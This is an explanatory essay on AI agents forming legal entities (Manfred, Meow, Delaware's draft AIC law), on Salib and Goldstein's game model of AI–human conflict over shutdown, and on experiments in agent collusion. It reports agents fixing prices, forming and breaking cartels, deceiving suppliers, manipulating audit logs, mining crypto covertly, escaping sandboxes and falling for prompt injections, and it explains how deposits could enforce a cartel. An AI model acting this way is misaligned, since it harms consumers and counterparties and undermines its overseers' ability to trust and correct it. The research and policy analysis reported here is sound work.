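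### Manfred applies for a tax number

On 1 May 2026 a developer named Justice Conder announced that Manfred, an agent from his project ClawBank, had founded its own company. *Manfred Has an EIN*, a blog post by the blockchain services seller BlockEden.xyz, reports that the agent filled in Form SS-4 on the website of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the American tax authority, and within seconds received an Employer Identification Number (EIN), which identifies a business for tax. According to the post, Manfred then opened a federally insured bank account in the company's name and created a crypto wallet.

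Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* quotes a post on X in which Manfred wrote, "I do not need permission to exist." Conder was more cautious, saying only that this was the first case of its kind "to the company's knowledge", according to TradeBytes.

The evidence comes from ClawBank itself. It is easy to believe that an agent filled in the forms, since that is ordinary work for one, but much harder to believe that no human was involved. A company is created when a state accepts its formation papers, and the IRS assigns its EIN afterwards. The EIN application, Form SS-4, has to name a "responsible party", a human with a taxpayer number who ultimately controls the business. According to BlockEden.xyz, either the form named Conder or another person, who is then the official controller, or it contained something that the IRS would consider inaccurate.

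The bank account raises the same problem. American banks have to record the name, date of birth, address and identity document of the people who own a business customer, and Manfred has no identity document. It is far more likely that the bank had a person's documents on file than that it made an unexplained exception. ClawBank's statement that ownership and tax rules still apply "where required" is consistent with the bank having a person's documents.

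| Step | What Manfred did, according to ClawBank | What the step required of a person |
|---|---|---|
| Forming the company | Started and completed the process | Normally, at least one owner of record |
| Getting a tax number | Filled in and submitted the form | The name and taxpayer number of a responsible party |
| Opening the bank account | Supplied the information the bank asked for | Identity documents for the company's human owners |
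| Creating the crypto wallet | Created it | Nothing |

BlockEden.xyz describes the company as close to a one-owner firm with a robotic operator, which is a better description than its other one, that the incorporation was a "category-creating event". If a person's name is on the tax form and the bank's records, Manfred is easier to control than an agent that has only a wallet. The bank can freeze its dollars, a court can order the company to pay damages, and the authorities know whom to question.

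The company also had no business yet. Conder had built Manfred to trade cryptocurrency, but at the time of the announcement it could not yet trade, though it could hold more than 30 coins and convert between them. He hoped to add trading by the end of May, but it is unclear whether he did. If the company made a profit in 2026, someone will have to sign its tax return in 2027, and the signature should show who is officially in charge.

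### A company for every agent

Four weeks after Conder's announcement, *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) introduced a similar service from Meow, an American business banking firm. A customer asks an agent such as Claude to set up a company, and the agent does the paperwork, applies for a bank account, orders a payment card and sends the first invoice. It can form several kinds of company in any US state.

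Meow is much clearer than ClawBank about who is in control. By default, its agents can't move money on their own. The customer decides whether to allow bank transfers and sets limits per payment and per day. For sensitive steps, the customer follows a secure link, so the language model never sees the account number. *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts*, a page by the investment fund Archetype, adds that the legal holder of the account is still the human or a company whose identity Meow has verified.

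Despite the similar headlines, Meow's agent therefore works like a clerk with a spending limit. More unusually, the service suggests that every agent could have its own company to keep any damage small, which would help the customer but not anyone the agent harms.

Suppose a developer runs ten agents, each with its own company and 500 dollars in the bank, and one of them causes 20,000 dollars in damage. The victim can normally claim only from that agent's company, which has 500 dollars, even if the other nine are doing well. Courts sometimes make an owner pay, for instance if he mixed the company's money with his own or never gave it enough to operate. He is also liable for his own negligence, such as giving an agent access to systems it should not have been able to use. But the victim has to prove one of these things, and a lawsuit may well cost more than 20,000 dollars.

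### How a company might lose its last human

Manfred's company presumably has a human owner, but the law professor Shawn Bayern has argued for years that an American company doesn't need one. He sets out his reasoning in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*.

His argument relies on the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members and normally don't have to pay its debts. Members can write almost any rules into the LLC's operating agreement, including one that gives legal effect to a program's output. Some businesses already pay their owners by formulas that software calculates and no human fully understands. An agreement could go further and require the company to buy, sell and sign whatever an AI agent decides.

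The members could still change the agreement and take back control, so Bayern's next step is to remove them. A founder sets up an LLC with himself as the only member and then resigns. More than twenty states base their LLC law on a model statute under which a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern points out that the founder can change or delete this default rule in the operating agreement before resigning. New York's law allows 180 days or any other period that the agreement specifies. If the agreement sets no deadline, the company continues with the agent in charge and nobody who can amend its rules.

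If one state allowed such a company, other states would probably have to accept it, because American courts generally apply the law of the state where a company was formed to questions about how it governs itself.

Lawyers tend to reply that a court would call this result absurd, or would find that legislators never meant to allow it. Bayern answers that legislators are becoming more open to software in company governance, and cites a Vermont law that lets an LLC govern itself partly or wholly through a blockchain. He also doubts that a useful test case would reach a court. Suppose a woman sells her house to an LLC that a robot runs. She is paid, and she never sees the operating agreement. It would be strange to let her reclaim the house because she later found out that a robot had decided to buy it.

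He also argues that no clear line separates a company without humans from one in which the humans have no real power. For example, an LLC's only member may have promised by contract never to interfere, or an LLC may have thousands of members who can act only unanimously and so in practice never act. A ban on companies without members would leave both arrangements legal.

This last argument is a good reason not to judge a company by its membership list, but it can also be used against him. If nearly autonomous companies already exist and a court can still find a person behind them, removing the last person is a significant step, because a judge can order even a powerless member to try to change the agreement.

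Government Technology reports that Delaware's Secretary of State, Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, thought an agent probably couldn't start an LLC there because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. This doesn't refute Bayern's argument, because in his example a human starts the company and then leaves.

The practical obstacles are more serious. A company without members has nobody to name as its responsible party and no owner whose passport a bank can check. It might keep an account the founder opened before resigning, but only until the bank asked who the owner was. It could instead hold crypto in its own wallet. Its one real advantage over an ordinary self-funding agent would then be that it could own a house or enforce a contract, though as a registered company it could also be sued.

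### What Delaware would require of the owner

Delaware matters because more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, are registered there. State legislators asked the Delaware AI Commission to design a "sandbox", a supervised trial with relaxed rules, for AI agents in corporate governance, according to Delaware News. A draft law followed in June 2026. In July, Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, the head of Norm Ai, which sells AI software for legal compliance, presented the plan to a national audience in an article (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026, in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*).

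The draft, Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. An AI agent would manage the AIC, which could own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Each AIC would have exactly one owner, again called the member, which could not be another AIC. An AIC without a member would have to dissolve, whereas Bayern thinks an LLC can already operate without one.

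The member can be a human or a Delaware company, but during the trial only organisations could apply. The member signs the formation papers, so an agent could not found an AIC by itself, the way Manfred supposedly founded its company. Under the draft, only the member can file lawsuits on the AIC's behalf, although several news reports say the agent could.

The member's main duty is to keep the AIC "adequately capitalized". Among other things, the AIC must be able to pay its debts on time, and its assets must exceed its debts by more than a minimum amount of capital set by the Secretary of State. It must also hold at least that minimum in cash or very safe short-term securities.

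Suppose the minimum is 50,000 dollars, and an AIC has debts of 120,000 dollars and assets of 200,000, including 60,000 in cash. It passes, because its assets exceed its debts plus the minimum, 170,000 dollars, and its cash exceeds 50,000. A customer then sues for 40,000 dollars over faulty work. Possible debts also count, so if the accountants include the whole claim, the company needs more than 210,000 dollars in assets. The member must pay in a little over 10,000 dollars, and if it doesn't, the company's creditors can enforce the duty.

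Stablecoins may not count towards the draft's cash minimum, which includes only money, bank deposits and short-term securities. Yet in April, according to Spotlight Delaware (2026), the investor Mark Cuban posted that a state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin, and Governor Matt Meyer replied "On it!" An AIC could probably still trade in crypto, since banking is the only business the draft excludes. But it would also need money that a bank or broker can freeze, so it would have to satisfy those firms' own rules on agents.

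The agent must make a signed record of each action it takes. The member must keep the business's records for two years after the trial, and officials can inspect them. Before dealing with anyone, the AIC must tell them who its member is, that the member's liability is limited, that Delaware doesn't endorse the company, and where to complain. *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), from the law firm Fasken, also describes limits coded into the agent, which the agent would have to check before acting. The June draft doesn't require this, though officials could add the requirement by rule.

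Each applicant to form an AIC would have to swear that it is technically able to shut down its agent. The Secretary of State could suspend an AIC immediately, and a creditor or the Attorney General could ask a court to dissolve it. If the agent stopped working, the member would have to appoint another within 30 days and run the business in the meantime. As written, the proposal would make an AIC easier to stop than any of the self-funding agents and easier to trace than a wallet.

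### How far the owner's protection goes

In return for meeting these duties, the member doesn't have to pay the AIC's debts. The member loses this protection if it uses the AIC to commit fraud or to break the law deliberately, or if it lets the AIC do business that it knew or should have known was outside the AIC's stated purpose. It can also lose the protection if the AIC had too little capital when the agent did the damage.

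Roman law had a comparable arrangement for slaves, who could not own property but could trade with a fund their master gave them. If a deal went wrong, the master was liable up to the value of the fund, or for the whole amount if he had ordered the deal. The Delaware member similarly risks the money it put in, and more if it is guilty of wrongdoing.

John Jenkins, who blogs about corporate law, asks in *Alternative Entities* (Jenkins, 2026) why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the AI that attacks humanity in the Terminator films. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, who drafted the bill, answers that every LLC protects its owners and that people form LLCs for this reason. The owners of a chemical plant have the same protection, although the plant may be far more dangerous than a program that sells software.

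The comparison leaves out the people who run the plant. According to Fasken's article, fear of a lawsuit against the company is only part of what keeps businesses honest. Managers can also go to prison, lose their jobs or ruin their reputations, and most of them have a conscience. An AIC may have no managers or employees. If the owner is also shielded from liability, the victim bears any loss beyond the company's capital, and no one behind the company has much reason to fear it.

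The bill could partly make up for this by requiring insurance or a guarantee from the parent company, two possibilities raised in Fasken's article. An insurer would charge more for a risky agent and might refuse to cover the worst ones. State representative Frank Burns thinks the protection will encourage people to use riskier models. *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the law professor Andrew Baker also considers the protection too generous.

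Jenkins also reports a nearly opposite doubt from the law professor Ann Lipton, who questions whether an AIC would protect its owner as intended. The draft gives at least one reason for this doubt. Suppose the AIC in the earlier example causes $5 million in damage while it has enough capital. Under one section, the debt is the AIC's alone. But the debt also leaves the company almost $5 million short of adequate capital, and another section obliges the member to make up any shortfall, which creditors can enforce. Read literally, this duty could cancel the protection.

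The member might avoid paying by dissolving the AIC, which it can do at any time. The draft then limits what claimants can recover from the member to the assets it received from the dissolved company. A court would have to decide whether the duty to pay had already arisen. Until one does, neither a cautious investor nor a victim can be sure whether the member would have to pay.

Courts in other states might also not respect the protection, a question The Innovation Attorney raises. They usually respect the limited liability of companies from elsewhere, but someone in Texas whose computer an agent hacked never agreed to deal with a Delaware company. A federal law would override the protection in any case. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, under which the builders and users of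 agents that hack could face civil and criminal liability.

### Whether legal form makes an agent accountable

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez argue that people will run businesses with autonomous agents whether or not the law is ready. Giving the agents a legal form would let anyone they harm sue a defendant with a name, an address and some money. If America doesn't offer that legal form, they argue, the agents will move abroad or onto anonymous networks that no court can reach. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee that worked on the plan, adds that agents are already making deals with no one clearly answerable when something goes wrong.

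Courts have not found this as difficult as Callahan suggests. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* recounts a case in which a Canadian airline's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but a tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable. An AIC would give its owner roughly the separation that the tribunal refused to give the airline. Willison (2026) quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier and his co-author Nathan Sanders, who want the law to treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. Otherwise, they argue, companies would replace people with AI partly to escape blame for mistakes.

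The existing rules do have a technical gap. An employer is liable for an employee's act only if the act was legally wrong. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* points out that software with no legal duties can't commit a wrong that its owner would be liable for. Many offences also depend on what somebody knew or intended. The Delaware draft therefore presumes that an agent intended its acts and any consequences that a sensible person would have foreseen. It also presumes that the agent and its company know every fact the agent holds or can derive from its training.

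The second presumption is very broad. Modern language models are trained on much of the medical literature, so an AIC that sold food supplements might be presumed to know of a side effect mentioned in one obscure article. This would help victims a good deal, although Fasken's article says it is uncertain how the presumptions would work in practice.

The argument about anonymous networks is less persuasive. An AIC's owner has to identify itself, prove that it has enough money and let officials read its records. A firm willing to do all that is already easy to sue. Someone who wants to run an untraceable agent would not apply and could still use a wallet. The state could learn from the trial how well-behaved firms use agents, but the trial would do little about the agents that Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez describe as beyond the reach of any court.

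David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, has called the plan a solution in search of a problem (WHYY, *‘Not putting brakes on’*). *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) gives some support for this view. It mentions a San Francisco shop where an agent called Luna has chosen the stock, set prices and hired staff since April. The shop opened without any special type of company.

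The activity log may be the weakest part of the plan, because the agent writes it. Fasken's article mentions recent incidents in which agents manipulated records and audit logs. At Alibaba, the team discovered its agent's crypto mining through a firewall that the agent didn't control. Bank statements and the computing provider's records would be better evidence than the agent's log, and the draft could require companies to submit them.

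It is also unclear whom an AIC may deal with. The draft allows tests only with a "counterparty", which it defines as an entity, and its definition of an entity excludes individuals. Read literally, this means an AIC could sell only to organisations. That would protect consumers well, but it is hard to reconcile with the committee's hopes for education and health care, and it may be a drafting mistake. People harmed by the agent who had not done business with it would never have received the warnings.

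### Money, secrecy and the timetable

Delaware has a financial interest in the idea. Taxes and fees from more than 2 million companies bring in over 2 billion dollars a year, about a third of the state's revenue. Spotlight Delaware reports that Patibanda-Sanchez described a new type of company as a huge benefit to the state's revenues. Each AIC would pay 1,000 dollars a year, so ten thousand of them would raise 10 million dollars, only about half a percent of what the state now collects from companies. The revenue would become important if people began to form a company for every agent, as Meow suggests.

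Norm Ai, which sells compliance software, also has an interest in the plan. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* points out that the article promoting the plan came from the official who would run it and the founder whose firm helped design it. According to Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), the state paid Nay's company $10,000 for consulting in September. Influence over the rules could be worth far more to the company than that fee.

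Outsiders would find the trial hard to judge. Most records that companies submitted would be exempt from Delaware's freedom of information law, and applicants could ask to be excused from other state laws. Nobody could appeal against the committee's decision to admit or reject a company. The committee would have to publish a final report within six months of the end of the last test.

On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chair of the US House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer that the proposal could protect powerful AI companies from responsibility for reckless acts, and asked for documents by 9 November. Meyer dismissed the letter as election politics. Some Delaware Democrats are also uneasy. State senator Stephanie Hansen, who had praised the original idea for the trial, told WHYY that recent incidents with rogue agents had made her hesitant. Callahan replied that those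 agents had escaped from technical sandboxes, whereas Delaware's sandbox is a set of legal rules. He likened the two to a firewall and a fire code. The distinction is fair, but legal rules can't restrain an agent that has escaped a technical sandbox.

At the end of November, the bill was still a draft that nobody had introduced. Legislators return in January 2027. The bill needs three-fifths of the votes in each chamber because it includes a tax. If it passes, companies could run tests of up to 24 months within a 30-month trial, and the law would expire three years after it was enacted unless legislators extended it.

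### Whether property would keep the peace

Delaware's officials want to make agents answerable to people. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein give a very different reason to let AI systems own property and make contracts. They consider future systems that match human abilities and pursue long-term goals, some of which will conflict with ours, and argue that such systems would be less likely to fight us if they could trade with us.

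They start with a simple game in which humans and an AI can each leave the other alone or attack. Humans would attack by shutting the AI down or retraining it to want something else, and the AI would attack by taking away people's power to do either. The numbers in this table are only illustrative, and the first in each pair is the result for humans.

| | The AI leaves humans alone | The AI attacks |
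|---|---|---|
| Humans leave the AI alone | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Salib and Goldstein argue that humans and misaligned AI would be in a prisoner's dilemma by default. If the AI leaves humans alone, humans get 5 by attacking and 3 by doing nothing. If the AI attacks, humans get 1 by attacking and 0 by doing nothing. Attacking is better for humans either way, and the same is true for the AI. Both sides therefore attack and get 1, although each would have got 3 if neither had attacked. Promises would not help, because neither side could make the other keep them.

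Salib and Goldstein think that giving AI systems contract and property rights would make peace more valuable, while a law against harming them wouldn't change much. An AI that can keep what it earns has a reason to work for people, and people have a reason not to harm a useful worker. Each deal can also be small, so if one side cheats, the other loses a week's pay and stops trading. This is much safer than staking everything on a single treaty. They compare the arrangement to how trade can discourage war between countries.

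Adding trade to the example shows how this works. Suppose each year of peaceful trade is worth g to each side, and the chance that trade continues from one year to the next is δ. The expected value of all that trade is g/(1 − δ). If the other side is peaceful, keeping the peace is then better than attacking as long as

3 + g/(1 − δ) > 5

With g = 1 and an 80% chance of continuing each year, the left side is 3 + 5 = 8, so neither party gains by breaking the peace. But a party that expects to be attacked still gets 1 by fighting and 0 by doing nothing, so mutual fear could start the conflict both want to avoid.

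But wealth also brings power. An AI that trades successfully can buy computing power, hire people and pay lobbyists, which would make an attack more likely to succeed and more rewarding. If its payoff from a surprise attack rises from 5 to 10, it gains more by attacking than the 8 it gets from peace. Salib and Goldstein's remedy could then make an attack more likely, although it is meant to prevent one. A limit on what an AI may own would reduce this risk, but it would also reduce what the AI gains by trading.

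The value of trade could also fall. If AI systems come to do nearly everything better and more cheaply than people, they may have little to buy from us. With g at 0.2, peace is worth only 4 to the AI, and attacking is again the better choice. The argument is therefore weakest when AI is most capable, which is also when a conflict would be most dangerous. Trade has also failed to prevent war in the past. Britain and Germany traded heavily with each other until they went to war in 1914.

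Another difficulty is deciding which AI would own the property. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which Salib and Goldstein wrote with Yonathan Arbel, opens with an agent that offers to speed up a user's internet connection. Once the user accepts, the agent makes seventeen copies of itself, consults a service that runs on another company's model and sends out many cheaper agents. It is hard to say which of these programs would deserve a wage or could be punished for a broken contract. The paper proposes a legal unit called the A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. Salib, Goldstein and Arbel expect such companies to respond rationally to incentives like liability.

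An AIC has a similar structure. Its agent can spend the company's money and decide when to pay out profits, but the profits go to the member. This gives the agent nothing of its own to lose in a conflict, so Salib and Goldstein's case for peace applies poorly to Delaware's plan. The worry about power still applies in part, because an agent that manages a rich company can use the company's money without owning it.

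## Experiments in which AI agents trade, collude and contract with one another

Salib and Goldstein want AI systems and people to trade because trade can keep them at peace. But if companies and shoppers use agents to buy and sell, many trades will be between two agents. Researchers have begun to test such trades, mostly in simulated markets. Agents in these tests have kept prices high without anyone telling them to, sometimes without exchanging messages.

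### High prices without an agreement

*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) put two agents in charge of rival firms. In each of 300 rounds, the agents set prices at the same time, then each saw both prices and its own sales and profit. Each unit cost 1 to make. Competing firms that each set the most profitable price given the other's would charge 1.47, while a single owner of both firms would charge 1.92. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention cooperation. The agents couldn't communicate, though each could leave itself notes for the next round.

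Agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 generally ended up charging more than the competitive price. The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One version repeated the importance of profit, and with it the two firms together earned close to what a monopolist would. The other mentioned that undercutting a rival usually sells more, and with it prices were lower but still above the competitive level. When asked, agents given either version said that undercutting usually increases sales, so the reminder probably changed what they focused on.

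In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, using the version that stressed profit. The average price was 1.79, about 70% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. The average profit was 43% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level.

In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) tested whether sellers compete harder when they use different models. Lee took the cheapest model from each of four companies and tried eleven combinations in the same kind of market, with four sellers and 20 runs for each combination. The competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price 2.05. Four copies of Claude got 79% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion, four of Gemini 72% and four of DeepSeek 24%. Four copies of OpenAI's GPT got none of it, but customers did not benefit, because these sellers' prices drifted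 up to an average of 2.62, so high that many customers bought nothing.

Mixing the models did not reliably restore competition. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers got 92% of the extra profit. One seller of each kind got only 2%, but that drop was not statistically significant after Lee corrected for testing seven mixtures. In the mixed markets, Gemini's high opening price tended to raise the other sellers' prices, yet Gemini earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged slightly less. A regulator who punished the seller that led prices up would therefore miss the sellers that earned most.

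Economists usually expect collusion to depend on the threat that a price cut would start a price war. To test whether the agents reasoned this way, Fish and colleagues went back to early rounds of finished runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. This raised the agent's next price by about 0.04 on average, while sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount.

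In practice, the agents retaliated weakly. When a rival cut its price by ten cents, even the more collusive agents cut theirs by only about one cent in the next round. In Lee's markets, after round 30, Claude and Gemini responded to a new undercut by cutting their own prices only about one time in five. A seller that dropped its price to 1.50 while the other three stayed at the monopoly price would have raised its profit per round from 0.20 to 0.34.

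The high prices may therefore have lasted mainly because the agents were reluctant to cut them, rather than because cutting would have cost them much. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the sellers kept their prices at 3.00, where each earned less than half the competitive profit, and described this in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium. A cleverer agent might notice that it could profit by cutting its price, or it might learn to make threats that deter others from cutting theirs.

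Customers pay too much in either case, but the law may treat the cases differently, because antitrust law generally requires an agreement and these sellers never made one. A merchant may not even know there is a problem. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them into collusion, it replied that it would not. They also quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who told a conference in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

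Airlines including Delta and Virgin Atlantic have started to use generative AI for pricing. The best evidence from real markets is about older pricing software. Lee describes a study of German petrol stations which found that margins rose after both stations in a local pair adopted such software, but not when only one did.

### Price floors at the vending machines

Agents that can talk to each other have made explicit deals. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, runs Vending-Bench Arena, a contest in which several models each manage a simulated vending machine at the same location for a year. The models order stock, set prices and can email their rivals.

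The most eventful contest so far took place in July 2026 between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. The agents knew that their rivals were AI systems but saw only human pseudonyms. According to Inc. Russia, Sol proposed that nobody sell bottled drinks, which cost $1.50 wholesale, for less than $2.15. Once the others had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it matched the lower price. Sol then complained to the contest's management that Opus had broken the agreement, and asked for a fine or disqualification. (The management accepted complaints but never acted on them.)

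Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six runs. It also sold stock to its rivals at a discount on condition that they charge the retail prices it specified, and threatened a price war if they refused. It broke 11 agreements, while Sol broke two and Kimi broke one.

Other models have behaved differently. Futurism reports that the earlier Opus 4.6 formed a cartel. Opus 4.8 declined to join one, apparently to avoid a penalty. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* quotes its reasoning that collusion was "risky and probably against the rules", and contrasts this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had refused on ethical grounds. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that when Claude Fable 5 competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only one to start price-fixing. Fable 5 also formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's internal business simulations.

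Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) describes a four-game contest in which none of the three models colluded, but all three deceived their suppliers. Opus 5.5 made up price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. GPT-6 Sol won three of the games and finished with an average of $10,530, about $2,400 more than either rival.

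These results don't show a trend towards more or less collusion, because each contest had only a few games, the opponents changed every time, and a model that colludes with one rival might not collude with another. The models in July also knew that they were in a simulation, which may have made them more willing to cheat. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, replies that people can usually tell a game from real life, but nobody has shown that today's models can.

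The agents are also still mediocre at running a vending business. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives Opus 5's balance in the July contest as $11,182, but the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* shows that this figure comes from a separate test in which each model runs a machine alone. GPT-6 Astra has since reached $15,515 in that test. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a good human strategy could make about $63,000, roughly four times Astra's balance.

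### Shoppers that take the first offer

In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, released in November 2025, AI agents act for both customers and businesses. In experiments, 100 customer agents looked for restaurants or home repairs among 300 business agents. A customer agent searched the listings, exchanged messages with businesses, compared their proposals and paid one of them. The researchers measured how much the purchase was worth to the customer, minus the price.

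The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool showed them the right businesses, but did much worse when they had to search among many options themselves. Every model also strongly favoured the first proposal it received, so answering quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

Some business agents also tried to manipulate the customers with fake awards, invented reviews and prompt injections. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted, but the strongest injections got GPT-4o to send all its payments to the dishonest businesses. These models are now old, and newer ones may well be harder to fool. The preference for the first offer can distort the market even when nobody attacks the agents.

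### How much of the money was real

Andon Labs has also let models run businesses with real money at stake, unlike in the contests described so far. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven physical vending machines that sold more than $14,000 worth of goods to over 500 people. In December 2026 it introduced *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a contest in which models think up businesses and compete for profit in the real world. Eight of the first businesses made 11 sales and lost $1,142 in total, including $503 lost by a service selling same-day funeral programmes.

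| Experiment | Who took part | Money | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fish and colleagues | Two sellers that couldn't communicate | Simulated | Prices well above the competitive level |
| Lee | Four sellers on the same or different models | Simulated | From almost no collusion to 92% of the possible gain |
| Vending-Bench Arena, July 2026 | Three shops that could email each other | Simulated | Cartels, and 14 broken agreements |
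| Magentic Marketplace | 100 customers and 300 businesses | Simulated | Strong preference for the first offer |
| Andon Labs' vending machines | Models selling to people | Real | Over $14,000 in sales |
| Make Me a Million-Bench | Models that start their own businesses | Real | Few sales, and losses at all eight businesses counted here |

The evidence of collusion between language models comes from simulations. In the newest contest, the models handled real money but had almost no customers, so they had little opportunity to overcharge.

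### A deposit that makes a promise credible

The cartels in the Arena were unstable because nothing enforced the agents' promises. Human cartels have the same problem, since no court will enforce an agreement to fix prices. A smart contract could solve it by holding a deposit that a seller loses if it breaks the agreement.

Suppose two sellers earn 6 each if both keep prices high and 4 each if both cut. If only one cuts, it earns 9 and the other earns 1. Each seller now deposits 4 in a contract, which destroys the deposit if that seller cuts its price and returns it otherwise. The table shows what one seller ends up with.

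| This seller's choice | The other keeps its price high | The other cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the price high | 6 | 1 |
| Cut, with no deposit | 9 | 4 |
| Cut, and lose a deposit of 4 | 5 | 0 |

Without deposits, the sellers are in a prisoner's dilemma like Salib and Goldstein's, so both cut their prices and earn 4. With deposits, each seller does better by keeping its price high. It earns 6 instead of 5 if the other seller also keeps its price high, and 1 instead of 0 if the other cuts. Both therefore keep their prices high, earn 6 and get their deposits back. Neither has to trust the other or know who it is. Any deposit above 3 would work, since cutting the price gains a seller 3 whatever the other does.

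The contract must take effect only once both deposits are in. If only one seller were bound, it would keep its price high while the other cut its price, and the bound seller would earn 1. The deposit must also be large enough to outweigh the gains from cutting prices over all the rounds it covers. If one deposit of 4 covered ten rounds, a seller that cut its price in every round would gain 30 and lose 4. The contract binds only those who sign it, so a newcomer can still undercut both sellers.

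The same device supports honest trade. Suppose an agent sells a calculation for 6, paid in advance. Doing the work properly costs the agent 3, and the result is worth 10 to the buyer. The agent earns 3 if it does the work and 6 if it sends rubbish. If it has put down a deposit of 4 that it loses when the result fails a check, sending rubbish earns it only 2, so it does the work and the buyer gains 4.

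*The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) gives a similar example, in which the contract holds the buyer's payment until the seller submits a mathematical proof that it did the calculation. Xu argues that agents need such arrangements because they can't sue each other, and that the contract can serve as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court. This works well for calculations, which software can verify, but less well for most of what people buy, such as meals and haircuts, because software can't check their quality.

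A price-fixing contract has to check prices, which is easy only if the sales take place on the blockchain. For an ordinary online shop, it needs an oracle, which can report the price on the seller's website but can't confirm that customers pay it. A seller could therefore display the agreed price and email its customers a discount code. If the discount goes undetected, the seller earns 9 and keeps its deposit, so both sellers again have an incentive to cut prices.

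Partial monitoring may not be enough either. If the contract detects a cut with probability *d* and the deposit is *D*, keeping the price high is the better choice only when

*d* × *D* > 3

A deposit of 4 therefore works only if the contract catches more than three in four cuts. If it catches one in four, the deposit must be larger than 12. A faulty oracle could also destroy the deposit of a seller that kept its word.

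None of the experiments above gave the agents such a contract, so its use by a cartel of agents is a prediction from game theory. The contract would resemble the criminal smart contracts that Juels and colleagues described in 2016. Unlike silent collusion, a contract on a public blockchain that punishes price cuts leaves written evidence of an agreement, which prosecutors usually have trouble finding. If the deposits were in USDC, a court could also order Circle to freeze them.

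### When every agent sells at once

Agents can also act alike without responding to each other, because many of them are copies of the same model. In Lee's experiment, all 220 Gemini sellers opened at exactly 3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers at exactly 2.50. Each agent chose its opening price separately, before seeing any other agent's price.

This kind of sameness can be dangerous in a financial market. Suppose 100 traders each have a 10% chance of selling on any given day. If they decide independently, about ten sell on a typical day, and more than 20 do so on fewer than one day in a thousand. If all 100 use one model and always reach the same decision, they all sell together about one day in ten and the market crashes, even though the average number of sales per day is the same.

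Something similar has happened with older trading software. In August 2007, many funds that chose shares by similar mathematical methods lost heavily within a few days, although the market as a whole moved little. The economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo concluded that one large fund had probably sold in a hurry, which pushed down the prices of shares that the others also held and forced some of them to sell too. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent in minutes after one firm's program began selling a very large position in futures, and the automated traders that bought these contracts quickly resold them to each other.

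The evidence on language models is less one-sided. In 2025, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee of the Federal Reserve Board repeated classic laboratory experiments on herding with AI agents in place of people. The agents relied more on their own information and copied the crowd less than the human subjects had. This is reassuring about herding in which traders follow each other into a bubble, but it does little to rule out the kind in Lee's experiment, in which the agents act alike because they have had the same training. Agents that ignore each other will still sell at the same time if they all have the same information and the same model.

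Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, discussed this danger in a conference speech in June 2026. She warned in *Agents of change* (2026) that agents which respond alike to the same trigger could make prices swing more violently in a crisis, especially if their goals had drifted from the original ones. The Bank had already announced tests focused on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). The Bank is now working with Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design cause herding.

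Breeden said this work could explore whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She also raised the possibility of building public policy goals into the agents' objectives. She noted that trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research.

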